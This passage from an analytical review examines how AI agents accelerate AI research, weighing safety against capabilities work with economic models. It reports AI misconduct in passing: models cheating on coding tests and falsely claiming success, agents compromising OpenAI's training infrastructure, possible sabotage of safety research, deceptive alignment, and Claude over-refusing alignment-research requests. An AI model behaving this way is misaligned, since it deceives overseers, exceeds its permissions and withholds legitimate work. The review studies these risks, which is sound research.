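The agents were nearly as good as the expert at finding features that respond to a concept, but much worse at finding ones that control what the model does. Safety researchers need to know the difference, because a feature that merely accompanies deception can't be used to stop it. Part of the gap is due to the test's design, since the agents couldn't try strengthening a feature before submitting it, whereas some of the expert's features came from a public collection chosen for that purpose. But the agents also often misread their own measurements, which a better test wouldn't fix. More capable models tended to do better, so scores will probably rise as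 models improve.

Even judging whether an agent has done good interpretability work is difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designs its own experiments to explain how parts of a model work. Its explanations seemed about as good as those of human experts, but agreement with the human explanations turned out to be a poor measure of the quality of the agent's analysis. An agent could, for instance, repeat a well-known explanation it had read rather than infer one from its experiments.

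The rejected paper on personas in the study by Kirgis and colleagues was also safety research by an agent, on a question from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The agent planned to show that traits it trained into a model would spread to other behaviour, but dropped this after one early test failed. One of its results did interest the human researchers. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect. A human researcher could follow up this finding, even though the agent didn't answer the question it was given.

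### Safety problems without a score

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though it is often the hardest part of an experiment. By this division, Anthropic's agents have automated a good deal of the experimental work on problems where people had already done the conceptual work. People defined PGR and chose the ten failures and the benchmarks for them.

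Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, because agents can now propose and test many ideas. There is some evidence that agents can't yet take over evaluation design too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with the ideas.

Some dangerous behaviour may have no benchmark because it is new, or so rare that nobody has observed it. Other failures might appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make each test of them slow. In the August study, a team could try about 150 methods in two days because training took half an hour. If each attempt took two days, five agents working in parallel would need 60 days to try the same number.

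Agents can also produce convincing work that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks with no clear criteria for success, where human judgement is often wrong, such as deciding whether good test results mean that a model is safe to release. Training an agent to satisfy human reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The agent's work could then look more reliable than a person's while containing more hidden mistakes.

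A large volume of research wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 20%. Copies of one model share their training and are likely to share assumptions, so ten studies by agents may provide much less evidence than ten by separate human teams.

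Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to problems like these. They chose their ten failures partly because they could use benchmarks to check whether a fix had worked. Benchmarks make individual errors easier to catch, but someone still has to judge whether they measure what matters. A model could score well on every deception benchmark and still deceive people in situations the benchmarks don't cover.

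Bowkis and colleagues describe what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. One test they suggest is to give agents problems that experts can check but non-experts can't, and see whether non-experts accept the wrong answers. Another is to test agents on research that people have completed but the agents haven't seen, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues did.

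## From faster work to faster progress

Doubling a researcher's coding speed doesn't double the pace of AI research. Much of the job isn't coding, and experiments need compute, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the slow part of a job holds back the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same,

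overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and an agent makes her eight times as fast at it. A week's work now takes her 0.5 + 0.5/8 weeks, or about 0.56 weeks, so she is 1.78 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote all her code instantly, the other half of her work would still take half a week, so she could at most double her speed. To become ten times as fast, she would need help with at least 90% of her work.

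The law applies to a fixed list of tasks, but someone who can write code quickly will usually write more of it. For instance, she might test five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If the extra code is useful, her productivity can more than double.

### The value of eight times as much code

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code meant for researcher uplift. He divides a researcher's output into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He then combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

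value of output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, then

researcher uplift = *M*^β.

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Kwa set the coding share at 50% because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is unsure about it. The uplift would be 1.87 with a share of 30% and 4.29 with a share of 70%. The eightfold figure covers Anthropic's contributors as a whole, and the coding share may differ between its safety and capabilities researchers.

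The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is exactly 1. At 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, they are complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes.

The elasticity hardly affects the result. Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

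| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who get faster at coding spend less time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they would need to be about 23 times as productive per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. When code is a good substitute, they move most of their hours into coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same output, but it applies to most of their work. The overall productivity gain is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

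They cancel almost exactly only because *M* happens to be near 7.4. Kwa shows that a small change in the elasticity σ, starting from 1, changes the natural logarithm of the uplift by about

β(1 − β) × ((ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*) × (σ − 1).

The middle term is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.39. If code output rose twentyfold instead, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. The formula will therefore become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

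The table also gives some evidence about the elasticity. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. He concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

A bigger problem is that eight times as many lines of code may not be eight times as much useful code. The uplift is calculated as the square root of the increase in useful code, so it falls below 2 if useful code has risen less than fourfold.

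Wordy code could account for much of the difference. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, finished pull requests had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed. Adjusting for Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. But he doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It has more than tripled since, and Kwa has heard little to suggest that newer models are much wordier.

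People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to display the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. If AI made code 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remained after correcting for that was nearly worthless, useful code would have risen by a factor of 2.7 and the uplift would be only 1.6. Some of the code Anthropic merges is for products, and this code can increase sales without advancing research.

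In another version, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code. The uplift is then 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after correcting for wordiness. All these figures leave out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83 would become 3.22. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5. That is plausible, but the uplift could be below 2 without any single assumption being far off.

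### Adding compute

Researcher uplift leaves out compute. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a rough formula that combines the two, which Kwa uses:

progress multiplier = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Here, labour and compute are the factors by which each has grown. If compute stays the same, doubling effective labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. The table applies the formula to several estimates for Anthropic, including the 1.55 from Greenblatt's Redwood Research post.

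| Basis of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Kwa, with less help on important code and a correction for wordiness | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 |
| Kwa's best guess | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| Eight times the code, half of time spent coding | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Uplift needed to double progress | 3.52 | 2.00 |
| Anthropic staff's median answer in March 2026 | 4 | 2.14 |

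The exponents are uncertain too. An uplift of 2.83 would multiply progress by 1.5 if labour's exponent were 0.4, and by slightly more than 2 if it were 0.7. So people who agree on the uplift could still disagree about whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

The multiplier leaves out growth in compute that would have happened anyway. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by this formula raises the total input to research by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold over the next two years while the uplift reached 3.52, research would have 5.1 times its present input, but AI tools alone would only have doubled it. Not all of the extra input would become faster progress, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Still, a warning based only on AI's contribution could come quite late.

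### What the companies report about their overall pace

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of" a lasting doubling caused by AI. It found the gains mainly in engineering and less in research judgement. That level of acceleration fits most of the table, but not an uplift of 4, which would have been enough for a doubling. Anthropic didn't publish its method, but it was either discounting its staff's answers heavily or giving labour a smaller exponent than Greenblatt does.

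In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's estimates have risen since then. In August, the company still put its acceleration below a doubling. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's November assessment, put it at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

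METR's assessment covers only capabilities. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate varies considerably with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.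 Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made them rise about 1.7 times as fast. If scores are rising only 1.4 times as fast, the figure for AI alone is about 1.3.

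The 1.7 is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's formula, but the two measure different things. Benchmark scores rise partly because companies train larger models, which they would do without AI's help. Suppose that half of past improvement came from larger training runs and half from better methods. If the runs keep growing at the old pace and scores rise 1.7 times as fast, methods must be improving 2.4 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take an uplift of about 5. AI may have been helping Anthropic's researchers much more by October than in the spring, or the benchmarks may overstate recent progress. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

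There is also disagreement about whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

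A few days later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that nobody could be confident of this after reading METR's assessment. He acknowledges that METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but considers the two models reasonably close. A threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the best outside estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3.

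OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable estimate of its overall pace. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that figure doesn't measure how fast its research is progressing.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. This makes little difference now but will matter a great deal if AI multiplies labour much further. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, holds compute fixed and changes only the elasticity.

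| Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 3.55 | 4.79 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 12.6 | 35.4 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding labour could multiply progress by at most about 2.2. This compute bottleneck is much like the limit in Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of 2, better ideas and more careful experiments could make up for a shortage of chips.

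Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

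The basic model gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and staff of 2.58, which implies that one can easily replace the other. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, companies bought so much more of it that compute's share of their spending rose.

Their alternative model, which counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models instead of counting raw compute, gave an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that progress requires labour and large experiments in fixed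 proportions.

Both models fit the data well, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training, a ratio of one to three in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't matter, but a change in the ratio over the decade could distort both results. The assumption is a particular problem for the alternative model, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. Epoch AI later estimated a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

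The headcounts also include people who do no research, and some of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu got similar results from most of their checks, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the basic model's elasticity fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements.

The underlying question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If these reliably predict results in large models, a better-staffed company can choose its few large runs more wisely. If many ideas work only at full scale, the company has to do large runs to find out which ones work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later review, also calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether the compute needed for experiments grows in step with the largest models.

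A company could answer this better by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and comparing their progress, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When faster research would keep accelerating

AI tools help researchers build better models, which then become better tools. This feedback could keep accelerating progress or speed it up only once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the feedback would have to be for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute.

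In their model, an acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

*Return to research* compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return is 1.

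Multiplying a model's training compute by 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The economists assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same, so they set *the effect of algorithms on capability* at about 6.5.

The remaining factor is *the effect of capability on research effort*, which they find the hardest to measure. For the product to exceed 1, this effect must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

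For comparison, they look at the 16 points separating Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave researchers no gain at the start of this period and, based on the answers from Anthropic's staff, a fourfold gain at the end. Since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

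Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only labour. With Kwa's figure of 2.83 instead, each point would be worth less than 7%.

But the 15% threshold is also uncertain, so the economists' calculation is useful mainly for showing which measurements matter. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 10 times a year. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year while research effort tripled, the threshold would be only about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and the 100-fold growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests that effort may now be growing faster than the economists assumed.

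The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect per point is probably increasing. At 15% per point, research effort doubles in about five points. In Anthropic's informal staff polls, the reported productivity gain doubled within a few months. If models improved by less than five points over that time, this would imply that the threshold had been crossed. The polls are weak evidence, but they illustrate how quickly the average could become out of date.

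Shortages of human judgement, data or several kinds of compute could weaken the feedback. Progress could also stall if AI improves only some parts of a system. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by at most half. Progress would speed up and then slow down unless AI also started to improve the other process.

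Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so a company with much better algorithms but no additional compute might be unable to benefit from them. But more capable models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which adds another feedback loop. That loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and find electricity to run them.

In a note on their paper, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR also saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae reports that METR changed its understanding of the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in this conclusion.

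An acceleration might also be narrow. Agents could become very good at speeding up training code, or at other problems with a clear score, without getting much better at work that is hard to judge. That would be enough to keep the feedback loop going, but the wider economy might change much less.

The current speed of progress doesn't show whether improvements are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, improvements can start to compound before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without compounding, for example because companies are spending more. A doubling of Anthropic's pace could therefore happen with or without compounding.

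### Checking the models against results

If AI is making research much faster, results should also arrive faster. One way to check is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that a model can complete half of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and now doubles about every four months, roughly 1.75 times as fast.

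That looks like a good match for the multipliers above, but the timing doesn't fit well. The faster trend goes back to 2024, when most of the four researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey thought AI was multiplying algorithmic progress by 1.1 to 1.2. New training methods and greater spending probably explain more of the early change than AI tools do. AI tools may since have added to those effects or replaced them, but we can't tell from the trend alone.

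METR looked for more direct evidence in August 2026 by collecting public records of discoveries. It found sharp growth in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into a system. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026, about 11 times the 2025 rate. Mathematical discovery also seemed to be accelerating, though METR found that harder to measure.

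METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic optimisation, which is closer to AI research. It examined seven long-running records of progress, including competitions to train small AI models quickly, a chess engine, software for scheduling and planning problems, and the theory of matrix multiplication. AI had contributed to two of the seven. In one, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, five improvements were credited to AI, but they made up a fairly small share of the total. In the other, an AI system cut an image classifier's training time by about 23%, which wasn't unusual for that contest.

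These records may be too sparse to reveal a moderate acceleration. A contest that normally produces four new records a year would average about 2.3 in the first seven months of 2026, or 4.2 if progress were 1.8 times as fast. A difference of two records could easily be chance. Some series produce records even less often, and one compression contest has had none since October 2023. An elevenfold jump like OpenSSL's would have been obvious in the busier series, so the records are evidence against an enormous acceleration of public work, but they provide little evidence for or against a multiplier below 2.

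Several of the problems are also poor proxies for AI research. People have worked on chess engines and matrix multiplication for decades, and the remaining improvements may be small or very hard to find. The two contests that involve training neural networks are the most relevant, but METR found it hard to say whether progress had accelerated in either. After months of little progress, the language-model contest has had regular improvements since September 2025, and some of the people who made them may have used AI without saying so.

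Differences in spending could explain some of the contrast with vulnerabilities. Companies have strong reasons to find security flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find and fix them. Nobody has a comparable reason to speed up a chess engine. The vulnerability counts may also exaggerate the value of the discoveries, just as line counts exaggerate the value of code. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months but only 10% more that attackers had exploited, although exploitation often comes later.

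Finally, AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, because a more efficient training method is valuable and publishing it would help competitors. Companies announce some gains, such as OpenAI's report that work by GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently, but these announcements are too selective to show a trend. Secrecy could plausibly explain the gap between METR's findings inside Anthropic and the public record. Outsiders could test this explanation if companies published how much compute they used to train their recent models. Public estimates have been uncertain since 2024, which makes it hard to tell how much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

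## Which kind of research gains more from the same tools

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast covers only capabilities, and nobody appears to have published a matching figure for safety research. Any comparison therefore has to rely on how the two kinds of work differ: how easily researchers can check results, how much the work depends on new ideas, how much compute it needs, and how badly companies want it automated.

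### A forecast for ten research areas

Jan Wehner, who writes about AI safety, tried to forecast the order in which areas of AI research would speed up tenfold, but not the dates. He counts an area as sped up tenfold when AI lets it make as much progress in one year as it would make in ten years with current tools. He picked ten arbitrarily, and thinks any factor from 2 to 30 would lead to roughly the same conclusions.

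Five of his areas belong to safety research: interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, alignment theory, scalable oversight and AI control. Alignment theory relies more on mathematics and argument than on experiments. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. AI control is the study of how to prevent harm even if a model is working against its users. The other five are capabilities research. They include agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

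Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI could speed up the work more easily. He then took a weighted average.

| Research area | Kind | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation and curation | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
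| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Four of the five capabilities areas gain more from the same tools than any safety area does. The exception is pretraining algorithms, where testing a new idea takes so much compute that extra labour helps less.

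The next table gives the weight of each factor and the average score for each kind of research. The last column, calculated from Wehner's scores, shows how much each factor contributes to the capabilities areas' average lead of 1.24 points.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
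| Limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Data for training AI on the work | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

These scores are judgements one author made in about a week. He skimmed papers and AI-written reports about each area, rated it himself, and averaged his ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight. The models were probably trained on many of the same arguments he has read, so their ratings are hardly an independent check. The scores also can't be converted into time. A lead of 1.24 points could mean that capabilities research speeds up a few months earlier or several years earlier.

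Wehner says his conclusions are sensitive to the weights. In the last column, the two heaviest factors nearly cancel out, because capabilities work is easier to check but needs more compute. Most of the lead for capabilities work comes from lighter factors. The two averages would be equal if the weight on compute were about 5.4 instead of 2.5.

The sabotage factor is the most speculative. An AI system with goals of its own might deliberately do poor safety research, for instance to avoid being found out. It would have less reason to sabotage work that makes AI more capable. Nobody knows whether the systems that automate research will behave this way, so Wehner had already halved the factor's weight. If the systems don't, the factor should be dropped altogether, which would reduce capabilities' lead to 0.94.

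The forecast also leaves out how easily many agents can share the work, where people remain a bottleneck, and whether researchers would move between fields. Any of these could change which kind of research gains more.

### How easily researchers can check the work

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it on a benchmark and change the training if the score is too low. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but can't safely test this directly. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about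 the model they care about.

How easily people can check an agent's work affects how much use they can make of it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. If an agent falsely reports that it has made some training code faster, anyone can time the code to find out, but if it wrongly concludes that a model is honest, the mistake may be much harder to find. A safety researcher would then have to use more of the time the agent saved to check its work.

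Scientific fields usually correct their mistakes through further research. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this process, because a company might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers their mistake.

However, parts of safety research now have benchmarks that agents can improve on, including the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied. Benchmarks could make a large difference in Wehner's model. If AI control were as easy to check as the average capabilities area, its overall score would rise from 5.78 to 6.69, above post-training methods and data generation. If the same were true of all five safety areas, capabilities' lead would fall from 1.24 to 0.06.

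AI tools are unlikely to speed up all safety research equally. Some safety problems are much harder to measure than others, and Chen and colleagues give the example of finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. AI could make safety researchers much faster at reducing failures they can already measure while helping little with the others, a difference that an average for all safety research would hide.

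Capabilities research may also become harder to check. The obvious way to test whether an agent can do a week's work is to give it a week's work, which slows every round of improvement. Safety researchers already rely on shorter substitutes because they have never been able to run their most direct test, which would be to give a model enough power to take over and see whether it does. Slower tests of capabilities would therefore narrow the gap between the two fields in some areas, but not in all. Researchers who make training cheaper can keep the model's ability fixed and measure the cost. Pretraining researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, which doesn't require it to finish a long task.

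### New ideas and engineering

Safety research will also gain less if it depends more on the parts of research that AI does badly. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

- carrying out a clearly specified experiment or proof
- open-ended technical work within one field
- turning a vague worry into a precise question
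- deciding which research is worth doing.

In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to help by a factor of about 2 with turning worries into precise questions, with no large jump within 18 months. He thought deciding what to research would probably be automated last.

One of Africa's examples is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide other goals. An agent can run a test for this once someone has written it. The hard part is defining the problem precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. He thinks most of the research agendas he works with are held up at this stage, and researchers on three of the five say they haven't found the right precise questions.

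Africa also describes slow progress at Google DeepMind on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge reach the right answer. The team was strong and had access to AI tools, but it ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as AI jurors whose judgements were too similar. Africa is reporting other people's impressions here. He says the quantitative evidence on turning worries into precise questions is thin, and his factor of 2 is a guess.

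Capabilities research also needs new ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was one, and so was the bet that much larger models would have new abilities. Wehner accepts that he was mostly thinking of improvements to current language models and that his forecast would be less relevant if the next advances came from a different approach. But capabilities researchers can keep making progress with known methods while they wait for the next breakthrough. It is less clear that known methods are enough to make much more capable systems safe.

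AI is also getting better at work that seemed to require insight. Africa expected mathematical and theoretical work to be automated perhaps 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning. When he wrote, the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

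Wehner's low score for alignment theory may therefore be out of date for proving theorems. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem captures what people were worried about. AI tools may now help a theorist answer a precise question very quickly, but they may help much less with finding that question.

When describing their latest models, OpenAI's staff credited Codex with some of the main ideas in pretraining and none in safety, which fits Wehner's view. But this evidence comes from one company and a small number of projects.

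### What companies want to automate

Companies have stronger commercial reasons to automate capabilities research than safety research, because better and cheaper models bring in more revenue. They are therefore likely to spend more money and staff time adapting agents to capabilities tasks, for example by connecting the agents to training systems and giving them practice on similar problems. Wehner gives every capabilities area at least 8.75 out of 10 for incentives and no safety area more than 5.38.

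However, much of what companies build for capabilities research also helps safety researchers. An agent that gets better at finding bugs will find them in safety experiments too. When Tan and colleagues tested agents on interpretability, the agents' scores correlated strongly (0.80) with their models' rankings on a general ability index. Even the best agent fell short of the expert, though, so general ability is not yet enough to match a specialist.

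Restrictions on a model can make it less useful for one kind of research than for the other. Africa mentions that staff at the UK AI Security Institute found Claude too ready to refuse help with alignment research. Safety researchers often need a model to behave deceptively or harmfully so they can study it, and a model trained to avoid such behaviour may refuse. Restrictions can also affect capabilities researchers outside the companies, as Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 did. Companies can lift restrictions for their own staff, so the restrictions probably hinder outsiders more in both kinds of research.

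Safety problems can also delay capabilities work, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them faster. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Better monitoring might have prevented these delays.

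But this incentive is weaker if researchers can move to other work. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra models after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Staff moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the restrictions hardly reduced the total amount of computing OpenAI did. OpenAI warns that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

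### Compute, and a researcher who lowered his estimate

In Wehner's model, compute is the main factor that favours safety research, because fields that need fewer chips should gain more from extra labour. Alignment theory scores the maximum of 10 on this factor, while pretraining algorithms score 2.1.

Much safety research needs little compute because it uses small or older models, or none at all. An AI-assisted classification of 477 safety papers and blog posts, mostly recent, found that 64% reached their central result either without a model or with models well behind the best available. Only 2.7% needed a leading model. Influential work was somewhat more likely to need better models, as the share that did not need more capable ones fell to 45% in the most-cited quarter.

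It is also unclear how much faster safety research would go if it had more compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a scenario in which safety research gets 20 times its usual share of compute. It assumes that half of the learning doesn't respond to compute at all and that the other half grows with the square root, so the pace of learning rises by a factor of

0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74.

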